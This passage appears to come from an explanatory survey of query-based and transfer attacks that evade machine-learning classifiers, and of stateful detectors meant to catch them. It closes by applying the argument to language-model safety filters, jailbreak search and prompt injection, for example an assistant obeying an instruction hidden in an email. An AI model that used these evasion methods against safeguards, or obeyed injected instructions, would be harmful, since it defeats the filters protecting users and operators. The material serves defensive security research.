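Here c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. They estimated the two costs from the rules of large sites in 2023. Facebook let users upload 1,000 photos to an album, but stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts for repeated violations. From these rules they guessed that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an accepted one.

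The table shows how many flagged queries standard label-only attacks make against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, counting the picture's original class as the bad one. The figures are medians for reaching an ℓ2 distance of 10 or an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. OPT and Sign-OPT look for the direction in which the boundary is closest.

| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
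| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 | 74% |

At least half of the queries are flagged because these attacks work at the decision boundary, where a small random change is about as likely to land on one side as the other. Attacks that use scores have an even larger share flagged, since they typically start from the forbidden picture and stay on the blocked side until they succeed.

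If a site suspends an account after b flagged queries, an attack that makes F flagged queries needs about F / b accounts. With b = 7, RayS would need about 35 accounts per picture and HopSkipJump about 256 under the same norm.

### Attacks that make fewer flagged queries

An attacker can reduce F by changing how he looks for the boundary. The label-only search on the toy filter started at an allowed input, (1, 1, 1, 0), and used binary search to find the boundary on the line to the blocked original. Suppose he divides that line into 100 steps. The boundary lies between steps 66 and 67, and he can find it in several ways:

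| Method | Queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 7 | 3 |
| One step at a time from the allowed end | 67 | 1 |
| Ten steps at a time, then one at a time | 14 | 2 |

Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. With N steps, the one-at-a-time search takes up to N queries and the two-stage search about 2√N. An attack such as RayS can often avoid even the one flagged query, because the attacker only needs to know that a new direction is better than the old one and can stop as soon as he is clearly closer to the original than before.

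These changes reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 but usually increased the total number of queries. On ResNet-50, the redesigned RayS made 103 flagged queries instead of 244, while its accepted queries rose from 84 to about 290. Almost any attacker would prefer the redesigned version. One two-stage version reduced both flagged and total queries.

The redesigned HopSkipJump needs far more extra accepted queries for each flagged query it avoids. Under the ℓ2 norm, its flagged queries fell from 953 to about 610, but its accepted queries rose from about 800 to 1.1 million. By the cost formula, the redesign lowers the attacker's total cost only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an accepted one, which is within the guessed range but far from certain. At one query a minute, the search would also take more than two years. A penalty for flagged queries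 therefore works better alongside a rate limit, because the attacker can't easily keep both flagged queries and total queries low.

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reach a median ℓ∞ distance of 32/255, a visible change, ordinary RayS made 225 queries, and 172 were flagged. The redesigned version made 311, and 79 were flagged. Under a rule like Facebook's, with b = 7, the attacker would need 172/7 ≈ 25 accounts for ordinary RayS and 79/7 ≈ 12 for the redesigned version. If an account costs $100, the redesign saves the attacker $1,300 per picture.

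The account numbers are hypothetical, because the detector's supplier didn't penalise flagged queries. Facebook also blocked users for only one day after a seventh violation, so a patient attacker could manage with fewer accounts. If the site suspended accounts after two flagged queries instead, the attacker would need 40 accounts rather than 12. But if its filter wrongly rejects 1 per cent of harmless pictures, an honest user who uploads 200 can expect to lose his account.

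Some services can't use this signal. A company that buys image screening routinely sends forbidden pictures, so a high share of flagged queries doesn't reveal its intentions. The supplier has to compare the queries with each other to notice a search.

### Runs of nearly identical queries

A misleading input has to stay within ε of the original, and most searches reach it by small steps. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive queries in attacks on ImageNet classifiers were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to find this closeness.

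Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that works in three steps:

1. Encode the query. A neural network turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. Compare it with stored queries. The detector finds the 50 earlier queries from the same account that are closest to the new one, and averages the 50 distances.
3. Act if the average is below a threshold. The service closes the account, and the detector clears its stored queries.

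The encoding makes the detector harder to fool than a direct comparison of pixels. Raising every colour value of a 32 by 32 picture by 0.05 moves it by 2.77 under the ℓ2 norm, although a person sees only a slightly brighter picture. The developers trained the encoder on pairs of pictures to minimise:

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

The lists e₁ and e₂ belong to a picture and an altered copy, so the first term pulls them together. The lists e₃ and e₄ belong to two different pictures, and the second term pushes them away from each other until they are at least m apart.

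Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would raise an alarm if they arrived in random order. They then ran label-only attacks, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Every attack in the table except the last had a random target class. The attacker loses one account for each detection.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
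|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, random brightness | 43% | 24,500 | 481 |
| NES, trained disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Search with a surrogate model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The last three attackers know about the detector. Two of them use what the developers call query blinding, which means altering each trial picture before sending it, in the hope that the classifier's answer stays the same but the detector no longer finds a match. The most successful alterations came from a second neural network, which the attacker had trained to make pictures look different without changing their class. This reduced the detections to 97, but needing 97 accounts for one picture is still a serious obstacle if accounts are hard to get. A version of the detector that compared pixels directly detected this attacker only 12 times.

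*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that a detector of this kind can raise at most one alarm in every k + 1 queries, where k is the number of neighbours. With k = 50, 14,720 queries can trigger at most 288 alarms, which is exactly how many the Boundary Attack triggered. The unmodified attacks therefore set off the detector as often as possible. This also means that the detector works much like a cap of 51 similar queries per account.

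An attacker can respond as he would to a query cap, by using more accounts or by waiting. If he sent 50 queries from each of 295 accounts, he could finish the average Boundary Attack without triggering an alarm and reuse all the accounts for the next picture. With a single account, he would have to wait for the service to delete his old queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculate that their best attack would take over a year if the service kept queries for 100 hours. Storing that much history is practical, since the queries of a user who sent 1,800 a minute for 100 hours would fill about 5.5 gigabytes.

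### Comparing queries from all accounts

Blacklight avoids the problem of multiple accounts by comparing each query with those of every user. To do this quickly, it reduces a picture to a fingerprint:

1. Round the colour values to steps of 50 on the 0 to 255 scale, which removes most small changes.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every stretch of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such stretches.
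3. Turn each stretch into a hash, a code that nobody can practically convert back, using a secret random value so that outsiders can't compute the codes themselves.
4. Keep the 50 largest codes as the fingerprint.

If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 codes with any stored one, the service rejects the query. The developers preferred rejecting queries to closing accounts, partly because an honest user loses only one answer when the detector is wrong.

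Blacklight detected every attack in tests of five attack methods on four classification tasks, with up to 100,000 queries per picture. On ImageNet, it did so after an average of 48 queries for the Boundary Attack and two to seven for the others, and it recognised 94.9 to 99.9 per cent of all attack queries. When it rejected these queries, no attack succeeded. With the chosen threshold, it raised false alarms on less than 0.1 per cent of the test pictures. The fingerprints of a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes.

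On CIFAR-10, Li, Shan and colleagues compared Blacklight with the 2019 detector, which flagged only 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of attack queries. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78 to 100 per cent of the time. The low detection rates mostly reflect the older detector's design, because it raises at most one alarm per 51 queries and so can flag no more than 2 per cent of them. The comparison is fair if accounts are nearly free, but the 2019 detector relies on accounts costing money.

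Blacklight's developers also tried to evade it. They added noise to the queries, shifted and rotated them, and took larger steps. Every attack that still found a misleading picture set off at least one alarm. In another test, the attacker stopped after each rejection and resumed when the service cleared its stored fingerprints. With daily clearing, the fastest such attack took 1,092 days.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

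These results did not hold up well against later attackers. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that adaptive attacks defeated several detectors. The main attack is oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in detail in *Query Provenance Analysis*.

An attacker using OARS probes the detector as a second model. When the service rejects a query, he learns that it was too close to an earlier one. He can use binary search to find roughly the smallest change that avoids a rejection, then run an ordinary attack with changes of that size. If the service still rejects a query, he draws another. This works well against detectors that judge a query by its most similar predecessor, an approach that *AdvQDet* (2024) also describes. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, OARS succeeded 77.63 per cent of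 the time against Blacklight and 87.72 per cent against PIHA, which compares codes designed to be similar for similar-looking pictures.

Blacklight helps this attacker by rejecting queries immediately. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had suggested delaying the response, for example by closing a detected account only when its query count reaches the next power of two. The attacker then can't tell which query triggered detection, but he may get up to twice as many queries from each account.

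Other attackers exploit the way Blacklight builds its fingerprints. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, randomly changed one value in every stretch by enough that rounding did not remove the change, so few of the codes matched those of earlier queries. They added this to the Boundary Attack and produced a misleading picture without triggering an alarm, although they give an example rather than a success rate. Liu and colleagues found that Blacklight caught nearly all rival label-only attacks, but a randomised version of their DPAttack varied its queries enough to avoid matching fingerprints.

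### Looking at the whole sequence

Later detectors look for patterns that remain even when no two queries are suspiciously similar. Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed query provenance analysis, which links each new query to the most similar earlier ones. In a typical attack, the attacker tries many small changes to one picture, moves to a better picture and tries again there. The links form a tree that branches out around each picture before continuing to the next. Harmless queries form scattered groups. The detector uses simple statistics to set aside most harmless queries, then a neural network to classify the remaining groups by shape.

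The tests covered four image collections and six attacks. Each attack was run in its ordinary form and with two strategies for adapting to a detector, query blinding and OARS. OARS succeeded only 4.08 per cent of the time, and the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent. This is a large improvement on Blacklight, but both adaptive strategies were designed for older detectors that compare individual queries, so the tests don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who tries to disguise the tree, for example by adding unnecessary branches.

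In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) look at how queries change from one to the next instead of at the pictures themselves. The supplement explains that attacks may be recognisable this way because some properties of random changes hardly vary in spaces with very many dimensions. For example, if an attacker draws a random direction with 268,203 entries from a bell curve, its length typically differs from the average by only about 0.14 per cent. Such regularities can reveal that an algorithm produced the changes, whatever the picture shows. An attacker who knows this could vary the size of the changes, though this might make the search less efficient.

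*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) says that stateful detectors have had varying success against such attacks. That is a fair summary, since each new design has done well against the attacks its developers knew about.

### Harmless pictures that look like an attack

Honest users also send similar pictures, which can cause false alarms. A fixed security camera may produce thousands of frames that differ only when somebody walks past, and a photographer may upload ten shots of the same scene. Comparing queries only within an account doesn't prevent these false alarms, because the similar pictures come from the same customer. Comparing them across accounts adds more, since many people may upload the same popular picture.

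A looser definition of "similar" catches more attackers but also flags more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically and gives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of detectors. At a million harmless queries a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces 1,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.04 per cent produces 400. A service can probably tolerate rejecting that many queries, but not closing that many accounts.

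The June 2026 method by Lee and colleagues is designed to distinguish camera frames from attacks using the model's scores. The first phase groups similar queries, using a loose threshold and secret randomness in the rounding. The second phase takes the class that the model assigned to the first picture in a group, and checks whether later scores for that class depend on earlier ones. Attack queries should produce this dependence, because the attacker chooses each query based on previous answers. The detector uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for such dependence, and needs at least 15 queries in a group. It can work even if users see only labels, since the service still has the scores.

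The main test mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera frames. The table gives averages over five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attacks detected | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: attacks detected | ImageNet: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned on this task | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
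| Two-phase method | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false positives came from the camera frames. Tuning removed them, but the detector then missed many attack queries. Lee and colleagues define the false positive rate in two ways, so the exact percentages need some caution. The test also shuffled the camera frames, which destroys any gradual change in their scores and makes the frames easier to tell from an attack. A second test used successive frames and still produced no false alarms. But if a scene changes steadily, as when the light fades or a car approaches, the scores may drift much as they do in an attack.

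Lee and colleagues also report that OARS fails against their method, because the changes needed to get past the first phase are too large for the attack to succeed. That test doesn't cover an attacker who lets the detector group his queries and tries to hide the drift in their scores, perhaps by mixing in similar pictures chosen without regard to earlier answers.

### Searches without a long run of similar queries

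A short search gives the detector few queries to examine. The 2019 detector can't react before the 51st query, but the two-phase method took an average of 45 queries on ImageNet, and DPAttack took a median of 39 against an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Blacklight can react to the second query, but it had the most trouble of any detector with camera frames. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated very short searches by keeping only a few evenly spaced queries from each attack. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected at least 89 per cent of each kind of attack. With ten, it detected 31 per cent of label-only NES attacks and 48 per cent of Boundary Attacks, but at least 91 per cent of the other three kinds.

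An attacker could also try to avoid similar queries by searching for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads the model on most pictures. He can test each version of the pattern on a different photograph. The pattern is small compared with the differences between photographs, so a detector that compares whole pictures classifies the uploads as unrelated.

Finding a pattern that works on many pictures is harder than misleading the model on one, because the model's answer about one photograph may reveal little about its answer on the next. It's unclear how many queries an outsider would need. He would still have to test the pattern on forbidden pictures to know whether it gets them through, and the filter would flag every failed attempt.

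## Can the attacker search without querying the target?

An attacker can search on a surrogate model, which he controls and uses in place of the target. He then submits the input he finds to the target, and one submission may be enough. The defender can't limit queries to the surrogate, so access limits can't remove the threat of evasion.

The number of queries to the target depends on where the surrogate comes from. If the attacker uses a public model for a similar task, the search needs no queries to the target. If he trains a surrogate on the target's answers, the training takes hundreds or thousands of queries. If he has a copy of the target, he can try as many inputs as he likes in private.

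### Searching on a public model

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues measured how often a picture built to mislead one model also misleads another. They used five public ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three sizes of ResNet) and 100 pictures that all five classified correctly. They first built misleading pictures on one model and tried them on the other four. They then built pictures on four models at once, using the average of their probabilities, and tried them on the fifth.

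The table gives the range of results across the models. The size of the change is the root mean square (a kind of average) of the changes to all the colour values, on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Surrogates | Goal | Size of change | Success on the unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any wrong answer | About 23 | 61–95% |
| Four | Any wrong answer | About 17 | 94–100% |
| One | Chosen class | About 23 | 0–4% |
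| Four | Chosen class | About 30 | 11–46% |

Untargeted pictures usually transferred, while targeted ones almost never did unless they were made using several surrogates. The changes were larger than in most of the query-based tests described earlier. With an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, no colour value can move by more than about 13 steps, so the root mean square change can't exceed that either. Smaller changes transfer less well. Pictures with a change below 2 still misled the model they were made on, but did not transfer well to the others.

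Liu, Chen and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial classifier without knowing its architecture, training data or full set of labels. They submitted 100 targeted pictures built using VGG-16 and 100 built using four models. In the first group, 57 per cent of the pictures received labels unrelated to the original picture, and 2 per cent received labels close to the attacker's chosen class. In the second group, the figures were 76 and 18 per cent. For example, a picture of rosehips with the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, was labelled "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The researchers had to judge closeness themselves, because Clarifai's labels differ from those of ImageNet.

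Building these pictures took no queries to Clarifai. At a success rate of 18 per cent, an attacker with many interchangeable pictures would need to submit five or six on average to get one targeted success. Under a cap of one query a minute, this would take about six minutes.

### Why misleading inputs transfer

Models trained for the same task on similar data tend to learn similar features and decision boundaries, so an input that crosses one model's boundary often crosses another's.

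Suppose an attacker has never queried the toy filter with four features, but has trained a surrogate on similar data. He starts from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), raises the features with positive slopes in the surrogate by ε = 0.15, and lowers the others by the same amount. If the surrogate has the right sign for every slope, he reaches the best possible input, even if the sizes of the slopes are wrong. The table shows what happens if one sign is wrong.

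| Wrong sign in the surrogate | Submitted input | Target's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.65, 0.35, 0.65, 0.35) | 0.55 | Allowed |
| x₃ | (0.65, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35) | 0.52 | Allowed |
| x₂ | (0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.35) | 0.49 | Blocked |
| x₁ | (0.35, 0.35, 0.65, 0.35) | 0.46 | Blocked |
| x₄ | (0.65, 0.35, 0.65, 0.65) | 0.43 | Blocked |

The attack can still succeed if the surrogate is wrong about x₃, because that feature has little influence on the score. A larger ε makes up for more serious errors. With ε at 0.2, the attacker who is wrong about x₂ reaches a score of 0.52, and the filter accepts his input. Using several surrogates also helps, since taking the majority sign for each feature can correct an error in one of them.

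Liu, Chen and colleagues tested whether real boundaries line up by moving a picture of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction. The five models' boundaries around the correct class had similar shapes, and all were closer along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. The first wrong label was "orange" for all three ResNets. Further from the original, the models gave different wrong labels. This helps to explain why targeted pictures transfer less often, since the attacker needs the models to give the same particular wrong label. The plotted area also contained at most 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for any model, so most target classes did not appear in it.

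The gradients themselves were much less alike. Those of different ImageNet models were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity near zero). *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) found the same on two datasets of smaller images and suggested that gradients may be too sensitive to small changes in the input to match. Two boundaries can have a similar overall shape even if their slopes differ at any one point. Gradients with a cosine similarity near zero may also overlap enough to be useful. By a rough calculation, the NES estimate from 25 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the true gradient, yet it is good enough for a search.

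The surrogate doesn't have to be the same type of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports transfer attacks between several types, including decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests, and support vector machines, which are trained to separate two classes by the widest gap.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

If no suitable public model exists, the attacker can train one. He needs labelled examples, and the target can supply the labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this in the following way:

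1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of each input.
3. Train the surrogate on these labels.
4. Make a new input from each existing one by shifting every value by 0.1 in the direction that raises the surrogate's score for its label.
5. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 2.

The new inputs show how the target's answers vary around the original examples, which random noise did not do well enough to train a useful surrogate. Each round doubles the set, so n starting inputs and ρ rounds take n × 2^ρ queries. With 100 inputs and six rounds, that is 6,400. To limit this growth, the attacker can let the set double for the first σ rounds and then extend only κ randomly chosen inputs in each later round:

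Q = n × 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of handwritten digits that they had trained through commercial services. On MetaMind, they started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. The surrogate classified only 67 per cent of test digits correctly, yet 78.72 per cent of the misleading digits made with it also misled the target. When they started with 150 digits from a standard collection, 84.24 per cent misled the target. An attacker can evidently learn enough about the target's boundary to mislead it, even from a surrogate that classifies poorly.

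The next table shows the share of misleading digits that the Amazon and Google services misclassified. The surrogates were neural networks or logistic regression models, which are simple models that add up weighted features. In the last row, the attacker limited the growth of the set and periodically reversed the direction of the shifts.

| Queries for training | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
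|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The attacker needs to train the surrogate only once and can then reuse it for many inputs. With 800 queries and the better type of surrogate, 96.19 per cent of 10,000 altered digits misled Amazon's model, or about 12 misleading digits per query. At one query a minute, collecting the labels would take just over 13 hours. The attack used only labels, so hiding the scores would not have stopped it.

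These results come from an easy task. A digit has only 784 greyscale values, and the attacker could change each by up to 0.3, six times the usual bound for ImageNet. Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, which helps explain why a logistic regression surrogate did so well. On colour pictures of traffic signs, the success rate was 64 to 69 per cent with the same ε. Those surrogates started from 500 or 1,000 pictures, so by the same formula six rounds would take 32,000 or 64,000 queries. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* notes that, by 2019, training surrogates in this way had worked only on very small datasets.

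Copying has since worked on at least one larger kind of system. MITRE describes a 2020 exercise in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the public interfaces of translation services to train a model of nearly the same quality. They then used this copy to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran change particular words, produce vulgar text or leave out sentences.

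### The copy of Proofpoint's email filter

In September 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security evaded a commercial email filter from Proofpoint. According to MITRE, they built a copy of the filter's model, then used what they learned from it to write emails that got past the live system. MITRE lists the case as an exercise, not a criminal attack.

The copy was possible because Proofpoint's product revealed its scores. An attacker could collect them from email headers, the technical information that accompanies a message, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry *CVE-2019-20634*. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), if somebody wrote to an address that didn't exist, a mail server behind the filter could return the message with the scores still in the header. An attacker could then change the wording, send the message again and see how the scores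 changed.

Each returned email therefore worked as a query with score feedback, although nobody had designed the mail system for queries. A rate limit on an official interface would not have applied to these emails. Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to invalid addresses before it reached the next server. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, which the company said would not make the filter less effective.

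Proofpoint rated the severity as low and disputed how much an attacker could achieve. It said the copied score was an intermediate result in a spam engine that did not block mail on that score alone and played no part in detecting malware. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scores continuously and separately for each recipient. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but a filter that changes often and differs between recipients should be harder to copy. Proofpoint still listed every version of its email product as affected. The case is good evidence that a copy can help an attacker get past a real filter, but it doesn't show that this was an easy way into most customers' inboxes.

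### Private copies of the target

An attacker may steal a model, buy a product that contains it, or download it if the developer has published it. If he can read the parameters, he has white-box access. Some devices keep a model in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the parameters even from the owner. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, that the owner of such a device can still make unlimited queries. A search of 2.7 million queries would take five years under a cap of one query a minute, but only seven and a half hours at ten milliseconds per query.

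*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify an attachment's file type and choose which specialised scanner should check it for malware. If Magika mistook a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF could go to a scanner that wasn't designed to recognise it. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so the researchers could do the whole search on their own computers.

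Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers used its gradient to find the bytes with the most influence, tried different values for them and kept the best. They changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as comments in a PDF. Changing 13 bytes was enough to mislead Magika on 90 per cent of files in seven common formats.

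With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had sent Gmail a few files beforehand to check that it behaved like the public version, but they didn't need Gmail's answers for the search. The demonstration depended on some favourable choices. They picked a file that popular virus scanners missed, disguised it from older file-type detectors and removed the ".pdf" ending, which some recipients would have had to restore before they could open the file.

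### Correcting a failed transfer with a few queries

In a hybrid attack, an attacker whose transferred input fails uses it as the starting point for an ordinary search. In the toy example, the attacker whose surrogate is wrong about x₂ submits an input that scores 0.49, just short of the 0.50 he needs. If he suspects that one sign is wrong, he can reverse one feature at a time. Reversing x₁ doesn't work, but reversing x₂ does, so he succeeds on his third query. With one wrong sign, he needs at most five queries, and he only has to see whether the filter accepts each input. Starting from scratch took nine queries with exact scores and 24 with labels.

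*Hybrid Batch Attacks* tested three ways of combining surrogates with queries. Only one was generally useful: starting the query search from an input that was crafted on the surrogates but failed to fool the target. Retraining the surrogates on labels from the search did not help consistently, and the surrogates' gradients were too different from the target's to guide the search.

On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the better starting points reduced the mean number of queries against ordinary models by more than 75 per cent. On ImageNet, targeted pictures transferred only 3.4 per cent of the time even with several surrogates, while the hybrid attack succeeded on nearly all of them. The 3.4 per cent rate is far below the 11 to 46 per cent in the 2016 tests, so a transfer rate from one set of models and methods is a poor predictor of the rate for another. The hybrid attacks used full score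 feedback, and the researchers expected them to work with less but did not test this.

An attacker who doesn't need a particular picture can save further queries by choosing the most promising pictures. In one ImageNet test, the attacker wanted any ten misleading pictures from a pool of 100. Trying the most promising pictures first took more than 70 per cent fewer queries than trying them in random order.

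Surrogates don't always help this much. In the 2019 test of stateful detection, the search that used one usually failed.

Hybrid attacks make it harder to say how many queries an attacker needs, because the number depends on what he already has. *SoK* classifies 164 attacks by what the attacker knows and can do:

- whether he can query the target before he submits the final input
- how much information each answer contains
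- how much data he has at the start
- how closely that data resembles the target's training data

The survey also considers whether the attacker can download trained models for a similar task. At one extreme, someone who sends malware to a stranger may get no answer from the victim's detector, and would then have to rely entirely on transfer.

Many papers ignore these differences when they compare attacks. *SoK* shows that an attack with surrogates could lose its reported advantage over a weaker query-based attack once the weaker one had surrogates too. The survey also criticises comparisons that give each transfer attack the same number of steps. A real attacker cares about time, and some fast attacks succeed more often if they can use all the time available. A defender who sets a query limit from tests without surrogates, or relies on transfer rates from short runs, may therefore underestimate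 the attacker.

### Attackers who hardly search

Real attackers may not need any of these methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that abundant evidence from practice points to simple tactics. Their examples include the 100 phishing pages described earlier. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises their finding more strictly, saying that Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't identify a real attacker who had computed gradients.

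Network intrusion detectors show why simple methods can be more practical. Outsiders normally can't query such a detector or see its parameters. Its inputs, such as the size and timing of messages, also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the argument that the most practical attacks here are blind changes, which require no queries and no knowledge of the model. An intruder might send messages more slowly or pad them with meaningless data in the hope of evading detection.

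Some simple changes work against many detectors. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, generate domain names to contact their operators. MITRE records an exercise in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks evaded a machine-learning detector of these names by using a general method for altering them. The same method evades most other machine-learning detectors of this kind. An attacker who knows such a method doesn't have to search for a weakness in each new model.

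The evidence on real attackers is biased because it comes from attacks that somebody noticed. A successful transfer attack may look like any other accepted input, so its use could go unrecorded. Nasr and colleagues agree that gradient-based attacks are rarely the easiest option, but present Gmail as an exception. Because the Magika model was public, changing a few bytes to mislead it was quicker than the laborious work of disguising malware from a specialised scanner.

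### What reduces transfer

A defender can train the model on misleading inputs. Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier, training with two values of ε. The table compares a simple white-box attack on the target with a transfer attack from a surrogate.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | White-box success | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
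| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Adversarial training with changes of size ε = 0.3 nearly stopped transferred attacks of the same size, but it worked less well against larger changes. With ε = 0.15 in training, attacks computed from the surrogate's gradient worked better than attacks computed from the target's own. This is a sign of gradient masking, meaning that training had flattened the target's gradient but not the surrogate's. Defensive distillation, another training method that flattens the gradient, stopped attacks computed from the target's gradient but not those transferred from a surrogate.

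Adversarial training also has to create new misleading inputs as the model changes. Google's service didn't allow this, so Papernot and colleagues added large batches of misleading inputs at intervals. They presumably had to build these inputs on a surrogate, because they had no access to the model's gradient. After this training, the model still misclassified every misleading digit built on a surrogate trained with 6,400 queries.

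Later results on ImageNet are more encouraging for defenders. TREMBA failed in nearly all its attempts against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 described earlier, but the attack had been prepared on ordinary models. An attacker can also use adversarially trained surrogates, which *SoK* lists among the known ways to improve transfer.

A developer who publishes a model can deploy a different version. Nasr and colleagues measured what Gmail would gain by retraining Magika from a new random starting point and keeping the result private. An attack that changed ten bytes then succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent when the attacker had the deployed parameters. But an attacker who trained several surrogates on similar files could regain most of the lost success. Using a different architecture for the private model reduced transfer further, although attackers could partly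 offset this by using surrogates with varied architectures.

Gmail now uses a stronger defence that the researchers developed with Google's engineers. Even an attacker with large resources now has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time, up from 13 bytes for 90 per cent. This may still not stop a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues note that most common file formats have room near the beginning for more than 1,000 harmless changes that nobody is likely to notice. An attacker can also prepare several versions of a file. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of misleading Magika, the attacker would need five submissions on average, too few for a rate limit to matter.

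## Does the argument hold for language models and their safety filters?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes, so attackers can do more than cause a wrong decision. OWASP separates evasion, which makes a model do its task wrongly, from prompt injection, which manipulates a generative model's behaviour by giving it new instructions. For example, an assistant summarising a customer's emails may follow an instruction addressed to it in one of them, even if it has read every word correctly.

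Many companies also put a safety filter around their language model. The filter is often a separate model that reads the user's prompts, the language model's responses, or both, and blocks forbidden material. Because the filter is a classifier with two possible outputs, the two-stage argument applies to it directly. The attacker tries prompts until one gets forbidden material past the filter, then uses that prompt. A jailbreak is a way of getting around a language model's safeguards.

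### Searching over words

Text is discrete, so attackers have to replace whole words or phrases, whereas in an image they can raise a colour value by 0.001 and measure how the score changes. A single replacement can change the meaning of the text completely.

But an attacker writing a prompt has much more freedom than someone altering a picture, who has to stay within ε of the original. The attacker only cares about the answer, so the prompt doesn't have to resemble an original. A 20-word request with three acceptable choices for each word has about 3.5 billion wordings. As with images, having many possibilities doesn't make the search long if a fair share of them work.

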